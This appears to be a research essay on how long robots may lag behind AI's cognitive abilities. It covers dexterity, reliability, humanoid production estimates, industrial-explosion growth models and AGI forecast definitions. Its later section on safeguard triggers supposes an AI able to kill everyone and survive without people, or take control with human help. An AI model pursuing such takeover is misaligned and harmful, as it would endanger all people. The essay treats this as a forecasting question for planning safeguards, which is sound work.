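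Not all robot makers agree with Physical Intelligence about sensors. Figure 03's fingertips detect forces as small as three grams, and Figure's *Scaling Helix* reports that feeding force measurements into an earlier model helped the robot notice contact and adjust its grip on parcels. The Decoder describes demonstrations in which a later version of the model took a single pill out of a box and pushed five millilitres from a syringe. Figure called those results "early". A company that wants to sell cheap robots would have little reason to pay for these sensors if touch mattered as little as the Robot Olympics suggest.

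A fair test would compare the same model on the same robot with its touch sensors on and off, using unfamiliar locks, jars and screws. If the results were equal, Brooks's objection would be much weaker. Until somebody runs that test, the evidence supports a narrower version of the objection, that robots without touch can learn particular delicate tasks but have not been shown to apply those skills to unfamiliar objects.

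### Planning and reliability

Newman also lists several abilities that have little to do with hands. A robot has to pick out an object in a cluttered scene, decide where to hold it and avoid knocking over whatever is next to it. It has to put the steps of a task in a sensible order and change the plan if a bolt is stuck or a child runs into the kitchen. It also needs to know about the particular place and the people in it, such as where the owner keeps the spices or whether a nursing home resident always walks with a limp.

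Language models are already good at some parts of planning, so robots' planning may improve faster than their grip. Gemini Robotics 2 can carry out tasks that take several minutes and hundreds of decisions. Physical Intelligence announced in March that adding long-term and short-term memory had let its robots do tasks lasting more than ten minutes. But an electrician rewiring a house works for days and has to remember throughout the job which cable runs behind which wall.

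Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence say in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task* that a lack of intelligence, not poor hardware, has held robots back. Physical Intelligence's T-shirt experiment supports this claim for laundry, where a better model made the same arms useful. It doesn't show that today's grippers could do most physical jobs, because even expert operators can't do most jobs with them.

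Long jobs need very high reliability at each step because every step is another chance to fail. A robot can do better if it notices and corrects its mistakes. In one film, Figure's robot failed to grip the last toy, then moved and tried again from another angle. Helix 2.5 also steps back to find a better position when it can't reach part of a bed. But some mistakes are hard to undo, such as snapping a part or burning food.

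Companies can also make an unreliable robot useful by letting a person take over when needed. Physical Intelligence and the start-up Weave Robotics put a laundry robot into a cleaning business, where it ran autonomously 92% of the time, according to Robohorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). If one person can cover the remaining 8% for a dozen robots, the business may save a lot of labour. But under Cotra's test, in which all the people are gone, that 8% could stop the whole operation because nobody would be there to take over.

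Measuring reliability is slow, partly because someone has to reset the scene after each attempt with a real robot, as *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* explains. It also reports that some teams have abused a public robot ranking, in which volunteers compare pairs of models, by signing up as assessors and not completing their assigned evaluations. Slow and incomplete testing makes it harder to tell whether an impressive video shows real progress.

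### Power and safety near people

Figure 03 runs for five hours on a battery. To work 20 hours a day, it would need four full charges of at most an hour each. The best four-legged robots last about two hours. Wheeled robots run for 10 to 20 hours because they can carry larger batteries and don't have to hold themselves up, but they can't use stairs or step over a toy on the floor. A factory can avoid most of these limits with level floors and power cables, so batteries matter more for work in homes and outdoors than for running an industry.

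Robots are more restricted when they work near people. Figure 03 weighs 61 kilograms and can carry another 20, so a fall or a badly aimed arm could injure somebody. Amazon's Vulcan avoids the problem by working in an area that people don't enter. Parada reports that Google DeepMind's newest planning model is better at detecting people nearby and brings the robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close. These stops slow work in a busy kitchen, and a walking robot can't simply switch off, because it might fall on that person.

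Safety around people, like battery life, matters much more for matching people at most physical jobs than for running a self-sustaining industry. A nurse has to touch patients and an electrician may have to work around a family, but a mine or chip factory could keep people away from the machines. In Cotra's scenario, no people would be left alive. Robots could therefore meet the most demanding physical requirement, a self-sustaining industry, without being safe enough to work with young children, although people would probably have to trust robots before they became numerous.

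### How close robots are to building the model car

No robot appears close to assembling the model Ferrari in the Metaculus question. The most similar tasks in Epoch AI's study are furniture assembly, where robots had demonstrated only parts of the job, and inserting small objects, where they were slow and often unreliable. Building a detailed car kit involves the difficulties of both tasks.

Epoch AI's furniture test forbids training on the particular furniture model and gives the robot at most four times as long as a person would take. Metaculus sets neither condition. Under its rules, a developer could build special grippers and collect thousands of demonstrations with the kit, and would need only one success.

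Suppose the kit needs 200 separate operations, that each has the same chance of success, and that one uncorrected mistake ruins the car.

| Success rate for each operation | Chance of finishing the car |
|---|---|
| 95% | About 1 in 28,000 |
| 99% | 13% |
| 99.5% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 82% |

At 99% success per operation, a developer would need seven or eight kits on average to get one finished car. A robot that could notice and repair half of its mistakes would effectively reach 99.5% and need about three kits. At 95%, the job would be hopeless without far better correction. Robots have reached 99% on repetitive work such as folding towels, and CATL claims the same rate for connectors, but no robot has demonstrated it on hundreds of different small operations in a row.

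A team that trained a robot specifically on this kit could plausibly close the gap within a few years, so the Metaculus median of November 2030 for the whole general question looks reasonable for the car part. A robot that could build an unfamiliar kit would be much further off, because it would have to apply its skills to new tasks, which current robots mostly can't do.

The date may also depend on whether anybody tries. Few customers want a robot that assembles one model Ferrari, so companies have more reason to work on laundry. But Physical Intelligence completed most of the Robot Olympics within months of their publication, even though no customer was asking for a robot to spread peanut butter.

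## How fast robots could be built and multiply

A single robot could assemble the model Ferrari, but running the mines, power plants and chip factories that AI depends on would take millions of robots. Once capable robots exist, estimates of how long it would take to build enough of them range from under five years to about two decades.

### Robot production in 2025 and 2026

For Epoch AI's April 2026 study, Denain and Rivière estimated how many robots the world makes and how quickly output has been growing.

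| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

The humanoid trend is the fastest, but it is also the least reliable guide to future growth. Doubling is much easier from a few thousand robots than from half a million, and most customers have bought humanoids for research or marketing because the robots can't yet do much useful work.

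So far the trend has held. If output doubles every six months, 16,000 humanoids in 2025 should be followed by about 21,000 in the first half of 2026. Counterpoint Research counted just over 22,000, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). But Smart Analytics Global found 19,100, and *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) quotes the head of a Chinese industry body as saying that China alone shipped more than 40,000.

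The highest count is hard to reconcile with the manufacturers' own figures. Unitree had made about 18,000 two-legged humanoids in total by August, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026). AgiBot had made 20,000 by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Counterpoint puts the two companies' combined market share at about three-quarters. Unitree's total excludes wheeled robots, so the industry body may be using a broader definition of a humanoid.

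### What would hold back a rush to build robots

Denain and Rivière imagine that robots become able to do most manual tasks and that demand for them jumps at the end of 2027. They assume factories would by then be making about 200,000 humanoids a year and ask how high that rate could be by the end of 2030.

Wartime production gives some indication of how quickly robot production could speed up. US fighter plane output grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before mobilisation for the Second World War and 2.8 a year during it. For Soviet tanks, the yearly growth factor rose from 1.32 to 1.91. In the most comparable cases, mobilisation multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. The same increase for humanoid robots would bring production to between 10 and 30 million a year by the end of 2030. Robots that could replace most manual workers might attract even more money than tanks did, but a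 wartime government can also speed up production by ordering car companies to change what they make.

New factories take time to build, however much money is available. A Chinese company in a hurry could probably build one in six to nine months, although 10 to 12 is more usual. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more, but converting an existing car plant could shorten that to six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, about 40,000 construction workers, and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run the plants. Those numbers are modest for the world economy, so the need for factories would delay a rapid increase in robot production but not limit it for long.

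Gearboxes impose a tighter limit. The fairly basic humanoid that Denain and Rivière analysed has six planetary gearboxes, which suit heavily loaded joints such as the thigh, and four cycloidal gearboxes, which are common in elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal gearboxes a year. If robots got all of them, that would be enough for 500,000 humanoids, about 30 times the 2025 output. The next scarcest parts are torque sensors and the encoders that measure a joint's position, with enough for about 1.25 million humanoids.

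Manufacturers can make more gearboxes. The work demands precision, but much less than chipmaking does, and Chinese companies are already expanding. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least quadruple by 2030 without any rush to expand, and think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible if there is one. Better hands could use up some of the extra gearboxes. Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and hands that complex could triple the number of gearboxes a robot needs.

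After allowing for factories and parts, they arrive at lower figures than the wartime comparison suggests:

| Humanoids a year by the end of 2030 | Denain and Rivière's judgment |
|---|---|
| 1.5 to 3 million | Clearly achievable |
| 5 to 10 million | Plausible if gearbox output grows quickly and factories open on time |
| More than 15 million | Possible only if things go unusually well, probably with simple hands |

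These figures assume that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers run the expansion. Denain and Rivière mostly leave out robots that build more robots, and they don't model a superintelligent AI in charge of the work. Both would probably speed up the expansion, so the range is conservative for a world that also has very capable AI. The 2027 starting date is an assumption, and if capable robots arrive later, the expansion starts later.

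In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd reaches a far higher figure by comparing the weights of cars and robots. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, each weighing 1,500 kilograms. If factories could turn half of that weight into 80-kilogram robots, they would produce more than 800 million a year. Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks production could reach that level in perhaps under five years. Weight is a poor guide to how many robots could be built, because a billion humanoids would need 2,000 times as many planetary gearboxes as the world now makes. A reader of Todd's post argues that robots are more like precision instruments than cars, and expects the expansion to take 20 years.

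In a comment on *How quickly could robots scale up*, Daniel Kokotajlo suggests that wartime aircraft production grew about tenfold in the first year or two and then roughly doubled every year. If humanoid production grew tenfold in 2028 from the assumed 200,000 and then doubled twice, it would reach 8 million a year by the end of 2030. That figure agrees well with Denain and Rivière's plausible range, though Kokotajlo calls the estimates "wild guesses".

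### Ten million robots as a workforce

At the top of that plausible range, factories would make 10 million robots a year. If each of those robots worked 20 hours a day, together they would work 200 million hours a day. At human speed, they would do as much work as 25 million people on eight-hour shifts, or 6.25 million people if they worked at a quarter of that speed.

Robots can also work at weekends. Each would work 140 hours a week, compared with 40 for a person, which raises the two figures to 35 million and 8.75 million.

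In the debate with Cotra, Lee guessed that a society run by AI would need tens of millions of people to do its physical work. The faster fleet could replace about that many, while the slower one, which is closer to today's robots, would replace too few. The speed of the robots could therefore matter as much as a few extra years of production. Even the faster fleet would need the right skills in the right places, and it would spend some of its time repairing and replacing its own robots.

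### Forethought's three stages

Robots that build more robots could eventually raise production far above these figures. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a research note for Forethought, divides the process into three stages.

The first is AI-directed human labour. Workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones so AI could advise each of them in real time, while other AI systems reorganised whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that better work by individuals could double physical output, better-run firms could triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs could double it again. Together, these changes would increase output 12-fold, which they round to about ten.

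That estimate looks high to me. Well-run firms are productive partly because they have good workers, so the first two gains overlap. Producing ten times as much would also take far more steel and electricity. But this stage needs no advance in robotics, so it could begin first, and even doubling output would help people build the first robot factories.

In the second stage, robots and other machines can do all the physical work, including making more of themselves. A network of factories would make parts for the machines that make robots, rather than each robot copying itself. Davidson and Hadshar suggest in their main text that the number of robots might at first double in about a year, but in their appendix they give a few years.

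Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. They expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubled after three doublings of the fleet, and each of those took a year, the next three would take six months each. The fleet would be 64 times as large after four and a half years, instead of after six years at a constant rate.

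The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build larger objects. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* calls it atomically precise manufacturing. Davidson and Hadshar think physical labour might eventually double in days or weeks, because small things can copy themselves quickly. Fruit fly populations, for example, can double in days. This is evidence that fast copying is possible, but not that anyone could build a machine the size of a fly that helps to make power stations.

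Davidson and Hadshar expect this industrial explosion to begin after an explosion in AI ability, because physical work is more varied than AI research, supplies less training data and involves more practical obstacles. They also expect it to be slower. AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, compared with perhaps every one to four years for robot technology. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as training ends, but would need years to make millions of robots.

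Computer chip production is also slow to expand. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that training a leading AI model takes about three months, while building a new chip factory takes years. They expect AI to take over software research first, then chip design, and chip production last, because production includes everything from mining to running the factory.

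### Binder's growth model

Binder approaches the question by looking at the whole economy, using input-output analysis. The economist Wassily Leontief began this work in the 1930s by recording what each industry buys from every other. In 1945, he used these tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. That is accurate for a five-year forecast of an economy run by people, but full automation would be a much bigger change.

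Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) sets out the calculation in full:

1. Binder starts with US government tables for 2017, which cover about 400 industries, and reads off what each one uses up to make a dollar's worth of its product.
2. Other tables give the buildings and equipment each industry needs, and how quickly they wear out.
3. Binder replaces the workers with $30,000 robots and with computing power, which the economy must also produce.
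4. After industries have used what they need and replaced worn-out equipment, they can put whatever is left into new capacity.
5. Binder then finds the mix of industries that can all grow together at the fastest possible rate.

In symbols, x = Ax + Dx + gBx, where x is the output of each industry, A is the inputs used up, D is the replacement of worn-out equipment, B is the equipment needed per unit of yearly output, and g is the growth rate.

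In a hypothetical economy with a single industry, for example, each dollar of output uses up 40 cents of inputs and 10 cents goes to replacing equipment, leaving 50 cents available for new equipment. If each extra dollar of yearly output requires 82 cents' worth of equipment, the economy can grow at 0.50 ÷ 0.82, or about 61% a year. With continuous compounding, it doubles in roughly 1.1 years.

Binder gets the same rate for the real tables if labour is free and factories keep their current hours. Each of the next rows adds another cost.

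| What Binder includes | Doubling time at current factory hours | Doubling time with factories running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour, with all output reinvested | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| The cost of robots and computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Construction and delivery delays | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Roughly half of the available output going to consumers | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

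Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and because new factories would have no workers to staff them. Once robots can do the work, owners can keep reinvesting. The decision to consume or reinvest matters more than any other item in the table, and it depends more on politics and competition than on engineering.

Binder's assumption that production methods stay as they were in 2017 is probably too cautious. Later in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder removes things that only human workers need, such as offices and driver's cabs, and allows for cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. With these changes, the modelled economy doubles in four to eight months. Giving up fossil fuels would slow this growth, because solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants cost more to build for the energy they supply.

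A few jobs that only people can do might not slow growth much at first. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour. That works for tasks most people can learn, but less well if the last task is repairing a chipmaking machine that only a few hundred specialists understand.

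### The slower start from today's economy

An economy can double every year only if it mostly makes the things growth requires. Machinery is about 1% of US output today, but it would be 17% in Binder's fastest-growing economy. Somebody would first have to build many more machine tools, steelworks and construction machines.

In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder works out the quickest route from today's economy to that one, with people's consumption held at its present level. Energy production is the best guide to the economy's overall size, because everything needs energy. It takes 4.3 years to double at current factory hours, or 2.4 years if factories run day and night. Construction delays and higher consumption raise the 2.4 years to four or five in the most plausible cases. The next doubling is much faster. With half of output reinvested and a six-month delay on new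 capacity, energy production first doubles after 4.3 years and doubles again 2.3 years later.

Robots multiply much faster than power stations because there are so few robots to begin with. When factories run day and night, the number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year and reaches the hundreds of millions by the eighth. Binder notes that the early growth is broadly in line with Epoch AI's figures. This agreement is encouraging because one estimate starts from robot parts and the other from the whole economy, but neither shows when capable robots will exist.

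### When a robot pays for itself

Investors would fund all this only if robots earned back their cost. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that replaces labour costing $30 an hour could do so in six weeks. The robot would have to replace 1,000 hours of labour, which takes just under 42 days of continuous work. But a robot that works day and night does the hours of more than four full-time employees. If it replaces one person on a 40-hour week, it takes 25 weeks to earn back its cost.

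| Robot's speed | Day and night | 20 hours a day | 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a person | 6 weeks | 7 weeks | 25 weeks |
| A quarter of a person's | 24 weeks | 29 weeks | 100 weeks |

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also relies on a robot doing far more than one person's job. It assumes that a $100,000 robot would do work worth five times a $50,000 annual salary, so it would pay for itself in less than five months. If its work were worth only one salary, it would take two years to pay for itself.

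None of these figures includes running costs. Todd suggested in January 2025 that the AI to control a robot might at first cost as much as $10 an hour. The robot would then save $20 an hour instead of $30, and even one that never stopped would need nine weeks to recover its price. Repairs could matter more. Lee imagined a robot that has to return to the factory after a week because an elbow motor has worn out. In a week of continuous work it would have saved at most $5,040 (168 hours at $30), so a $5,000 repair would cancel almost all of the savings.

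Even the slower payback times would attract investors, because few investments earn back their cost in two years. Binder's growth result doesn't depend on the six-week figure either. If robots and the computing needed to replace workers cost ten times as much, the economy in Binder's model still doubles in 2.1 years at current factory hours, compared with 1.2 years at the original costs.

### Why the estimates differ

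The authors start counting at different moments and allow for different kinds of help.

| Estimate | Starting point | Who or what does the work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denain and Rivière | Demand for capable robots jumps | Ordinary people | Plausibly 5 to 10 million humanoids a year after three years |
| Todd | Robots can do many physical jobs | Converted car factories, perhaps with AI help | About a billion a year, perhaps in under five years |
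| Davidson and Hadshar | Machines can do all physical work | Robots directed by AI | Robots double in a year to a few years, then faster |
| Binder | AI and robots can replace all workers | Robots, using 2017 methods | Energy output doubles in about four years, then much faster |
| Lee | A working prototype matches the human body | Companies expanding at an ordinary pace | 100 million to a billion robots after 10 to 20 years |

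Lee and the others differ partly because they make different assumptions about demand. Lee expects companies to expand only as robots become reliable and cheap to repair, while the others mostly assume that robots are already good enough to attract heavy investment. Lee's 10 to 20 years is more believable if early robots are slow and often break, but the wartime comparison is better if one design works well in thousands of factories from the start.

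Binder also assumes that somebody wants the growth. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would buy a car every other day, and another replied that rival states could keep building for an arms race. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), thinks Binder has shown that an industrial explosion is possible but not how likely it is. That seems right, since we can't learn whether governments will allow factories to multiply from a calculation of how fast they could.

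The remaining difference is how closely each author looks at individual parts. Denain and Rivière found the gearbox limit by counting components. Binder's model of the transition has only 71 sectors, so it could miss a shortage of one small part within a large industry. When another reader raised this problem about advanced chips, Binder doubted that chips would delay growth, but admitted that the sector totals might hide such a bottleneck and planned to check. The same check for gearboxes would show whether Binder's 20 million robots could exist by the fourth year.

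## What each definition implies for when risk arrives

Producing enough robots is the last of three steps between AI that can do computer-based work and AI that can run a physical economy. AI must also learn to control robots, and engineers may have to improve the machines. The physical lag is therefore the sum of three delays, minus any time when they overlap:

physical lag = control delay + hardware delay + building delay − overlap

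- The control delay starts when AI matches people at computer-based work. It ends when AI can operate a robot as well as a skilled person operating the same robot remotely.
- The hardware delay is the further time until robots are good enough for a skilled remote operator to do most physical jobs as well as a person on the spot.
- The building delay is the further time until there are enough robots to do the work.

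Researchers can measure the first two separately by comparing AI with human operators. Physical Intelligence's model already folds T-shirts as well as expert operators using the same arms, so for that task the control delay is over. But those experts couldn't rewire a house with the same arms, so better AI wouldn't make the arms capable of it either.

AI can match people at most physical jobs in tests after the first two delays, but it can replace them across an economy only after the third.

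### When the delays overlap

Companies are already working on all three steps. In a debate with Lee, Cotra said the ten-year forecast for a self-sufficient AI population assumes that companies will automate the physical side of AI production at the same time as the software.

Control and hardware overlap most easily, because engineers can test new hands while AI practises on older robots. The wait for both is then only as long as the longer delay. Building can also overlap with them. Denain and Rivière point out that capable robots already in use would generate training data for better ones. Factories might not need to wait for an excellent hand either. Lee thinks cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, although people might have to fit machines with bigger knobs.

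Manufacturing robot hands and training AI to use them are harder to overlap with design work while the design keeps changing. A company that equips a factory to make ten million hands may have to replace much of the equipment when a better hand appears, and until a new hand is built, AI can practise with it only in simulation.

### An example with cognitive parity in 2030

Suppose AI matches people at computer-based work at the start of 2030. Every number in this example is an assumption used to illustrate the definitions, not to predict dates.

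| Assumed delay in years | Quick | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Hardware | 0 | 4 | 15 |
| Building | 3 | 6 | 20 |
| Total without overlap | 4 | 12 | 40 |

Binder's work supports the quick values. *The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that fine hand control consists mostly of movements lasting a second or two, so a fleet of robot arms or a simulator could practise enormous numbers of them. It also argues that AI able to do all remote work would already be good at learning unwritten know-how. The hardware value of zero follows Binder's view that existing machines are good enough, and three years of building is in line with the faster production estimates.

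The slow values are closer to the experience of people who have watched robots develop. Lee recalls that Waymo's self-driving car software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, but it was very hard to predict how long reaching 99.99% would take. Brooks writes in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that new research ideas take 10 to 20 years to reach solid laboratory demonstrations. If robots need a new kind of artificial skin, 15 years is quite possible. The top of Lee's range for going from a prototype to robots everywhere is 20 years.

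The slow total also fits Lee's forecast. Lee's median estimate for a self-sufficient AI population is 50 years away, but Lee would not be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten. That leaves a gap of about 40 years. The middle values are a compromise between the two views.

The next table applies these delays to the five grades of physical requirement, assuming that every definition also requires cognitive parity.

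| What the definition requires | Delays included | Quick | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No physical ability | None | 2030 | 2030 | 2030 |
| Control of existing machines through a computer | None | 2030 | 2030 | 2030 |
| One demonstrated robot task | Control | 2031 | 2032 | 2035 |
| Parity with people in most physical jobs | Control and hardware | 2031 | 2036 | 2050 |
| A self-sustaining industry | All three | 2034 | 2042 | 2070 |

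The second row has no delay because laboratory instruments and similar machines already take commands over a network. The date for the single robot task is the least certain, because a developer could finish training a robot for that one task before 2030, in which case the task would add no delay.

The milestone in the table's last row could arrive sooner than shown, because an industry designed around robots might not need machines that can do most human jobs. Overlapping the stages of work would also bring the dates forward. In the middle case, if work on control and hardware both started in 2030, robots would match people in most physical jobs in 2034 and a self-sustaining industry would exist in 2040. If factories also started expanding two years before the hardware was finished, that industry would exist in 2038.

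Uncertainty about the delays, however, makes the likely date later. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, in which Greenblatt updates a set of AI forecasts, explains that each delay has some chance of being very long, and these chances accumulate when the delays are added together. For example, suppose each of three independent delays is equally likely to last one, two or six years. Each has a median of two years, but the median of their total is nine years, not six. Anyone who treats the middle values above as medians should therefore expect the self-sustaining industry later than 2042, unless the delays overlap.

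### Late safeguards and early alarms

A trigger for safeguards can come too late or too early, and which error a definition causes depends on whether the harm needs robots.

The table below uses the middle case. It assumes that harms such as cyberattacks become possible at cognitive parity in 2030, although some may be possible sooner. For AI to kill everyone and survive without them, it would need a self-sustaining industry, so the table assumes this becomes possible in 2042.

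| Trigger for safeguards | Year | Harm that needs no robots | Harm that needs a self-sustaining industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive parity only | 2030 | On time | 12 years early |
| Also one robot task | 2032 | 2 years late | 10 years early |
| Also parity in most physical jobs | 2036 | 6 years late | 6 years early |
| Also a self-sustaining industry | 2042 | 12 years late | On time |

In the quick case, the largest errors in each direction are four years, and in the slow case they are 40.

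Which error costs more depends on how likely and how severe the harm is. Suppose safeguards cost $1 billion a year and would prevent a $1 trillion catastrophe, and there is a 90% chance that the catastrophe requires a self-sustaining industry. The cognitive-only trigger would require 12 more years of safeguards than a trigger that waits for the industry, at an extra cost of $12 billion.

The later trigger has a 10% chance of leaving people unprotected for those 12 years. If the chance of the catastrophe is 1% in each of those years, it is about 11.4% over the whole period, and the expected loss is $11.4 billion (10% × 11.4% × $1 trillion). The two triggers therefore cost about the same, even though the harm very probably needs robots. The early trigger would be much cheaper if the yearly chance were 2%, and the later trigger would be much cheaper if it were 0.1%.

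A trigger that comes 40 years early may not protect anybody, because companies could abandon the safeguards long before they matter. The last column of the table probably also makes the late trigger look better than it is, because AI could take control with human help years before it could survive alone. By 2042, people might no longer be able to impose safeguards.

### When a short lag makes the definition unimportant

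In the quick case, robots match people in most physical jobs one year after AI matches them at computer-based work. If a forecaster thinks cognitive parity could come at any time between 2028 and 2045, the extra year hardly affects the forecast. Binder makes a similar point about the time it takes to put AGI to use, writing that "a few years of diffusion is a rounding error" compared with the uncertainty about whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

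Cotra seems to disagree, writing in Planned Obsolescence that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. Both can be right, because the same lag is a larger share of a short forecast than of a long one. With a four-year lag, someone who expects cognitive parity in two years expects a self-sustaining industry in six, which is three times as long. Someone who expects cognitive parity in 20 years expects that industry in 24, which is a fifth longer.

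A delay that barely changes a forecast can still matter for safeguards, because a year without protection is equally dangerous whether it begins in 2030 or 2050. By Binder's own figures, if economies double every year, a two-year head start gives a country four times its rival's production, which could decide a war.

### Different AGI dates for the same future

Suppose Ana says AGI will arrive in 2030 and Ben says 2042. Ana means AI that can do any computer-based job, while Ben means AI that could keep an industry running without people. If both accept the middle column of dates, they agree about when each kind of AI will arrive and disagree only about which one to call AGI.

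Carla also says 2042, but she means computer-based work. If she accepts the same 12-year lag, she expects a self-sustaining industry in 2054, so she and Ben disagree even though they give the same date.

To translate between two forecasts:

1. Work out which physical requirement each person's definition contains.
2. Ask each person how long they expect the delays between those requirements to last.
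3. Use each person's own delays to convert both forecasts to the same requirement.
4. Compare the new dates. Any difference that remains is a disagreement about the future.

Greenblatt's forecasts can be compared with Cotra's because the two sets appear side by side and cover similar milestones. "Parity" is the middle of Cotra's three levels of automation, at which a field would lose more by giving up its AI than by giving up its people.

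| Milestone | Cotra's median | Greenblatt's median |
|---|---|---|
| Parity in AI research | Early 2030 | Early 2031 |
| Parity in producing and powering AI | Mid-2032 | Late 2034 |

Cotra's and Greenblatt's dates differ by about a year for research and by a little over two years for production. Part of the production gap comes from wording, because Greenblatt's milestone includes everything needed to win wars. Comparing Cotra's research date with Greenblatt's production date would make them seem more than four years apart.

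Subtracting one median from the other can give a misleading estimate of the lag, as an example from Redwood Research shows. Greenblatt's medians for parity in AI research and for AI that outperforms top experts at remote work are about three and a half years apart. But if research parity comes before 2035, Greenblatt's median for the time between them is only about 1.75 years. Greenblatt also expects a shorter wait if research parity arrives early. In step 2, it is therefore better to ask how long the lag would be if cognitive parity came in a particular year.

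Some definitions also rest on an implicit forecast of how soon capable robots will follow AI that does most knowledge work. Second Thoughts defined AGI on the assumption that they would follow "within a few years at most". A reader who rejects that assumption could use the same definition and agree about when AI will master knowledge work, yet give a much later date for AGI.

### Ways to avoid a single choice

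Cotra proposes separate cognitive and physical thresholds, with one set of milestones for AI research and another for AI production, which covers everything from chip factories to power plants. Each set consists of adequacy, parity and supremacy. Companies could then introduce protection against cyberattacks without waiting for robots, and governments could prepare separately for AI that no longer needs people.

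The physical milestones are hard to observe. Cotra notes that nobody would hand over AI research to systems that could barely do it, so we might not notice when they first became able to. The same is true of running a chip factory. The physical threshold also depends on the world's stock of robots, so a government or an independent group would have to track it.

Two thresholds may also be too few. Davidson and colleagues expect chip design to be automated after software research but before chip production. Chip design is mostly cognitive work, but it relies on physical experiments and on skills that specialists pass on in person. AI might therefore pass a threshold based on software research well before it could design better chips, and design better chips well before robots could make them.

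*AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), a list drawn up by Arb Research, contains pairs of questions that differ only in whether a model must pass a robot test. Both questions in a pair ask how many years will pass between such a model and the point when AI could automate a given share of labour. The first counts from a model that could meet Metaculus's whole general AI question, and the second from a model that meets only the parts without robotics. If a forecaster answers four years to the first and seven to the second for half of all labour, they expect the robot test to add three years to the arrival of general AI.

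Comparing paired questions is the cleanest way to find out how much the robot test contributes to the gap between the Metaculus dates. Metaculus later turned some of the list's questions into a forecasting series. Each pair measures only the delay from its particular test, and that delay could be zero even if robots can't yet do most physical jobs. The Arb questions would also be hard to score, because someone would have to judge what share of labour AI could automate.

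Forecasters could give the chance that robots will match people in most physical jobs within one, three, ten or thirty years of AI reaching cognitive parity. Readers could then convert forecasts between definitions that require physical ability and those that don't, without subtracting medians. Each forecaster's probabilities would also show whether they expect a ten-year lag or are torn between one year and thirty.

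Forecasters can't start timing the gap between cognitive parity and physical ability until they agree that AI has reached cognitive parity, and they might then wait decades to score their forecasts. Three shorter-term questions would give earlier results: when AI will match skilled remote operators on the same robots, when those operators will match people working on the spot, and when factories will have made a stated number of suitable robots. Forecasters could learn from the first answer even if the third was still many years away.

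Some physical indicators can provide evidence about the delays before AI reaches any of these thresholds. Cotra would track the quality of robot hands and the number of humanoid robots that factories make, while Lee would especially watch cost and ease of repair. The Arb list includes the number of cities with driverless taxis and a fall in job openings for warehouse staff and carers. Metaculus forecasters have given a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks will cost less than $20,000 by 2030.

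Each indicator is useful only for the delay it measures. A cheap robot is evidence of progress in building robots, but it may still be clumsy. A robot that passes a difficult manipulation test may cost a million dollars. Progress can also stall near the end, as Waymo's did between 99% and 99.99% reliability.

People may also interpret the same indicator differently. Suppose specialised machines take over most factory work but companies make few humanoids. Lee would see this as a sign that people will remain essential for the last few tasks, whereas Cotra would count the automation as progress towards self-sufficiency. The evidence would be more useful if Lee and Cotra wrote down now how much each result would change their forecasts.
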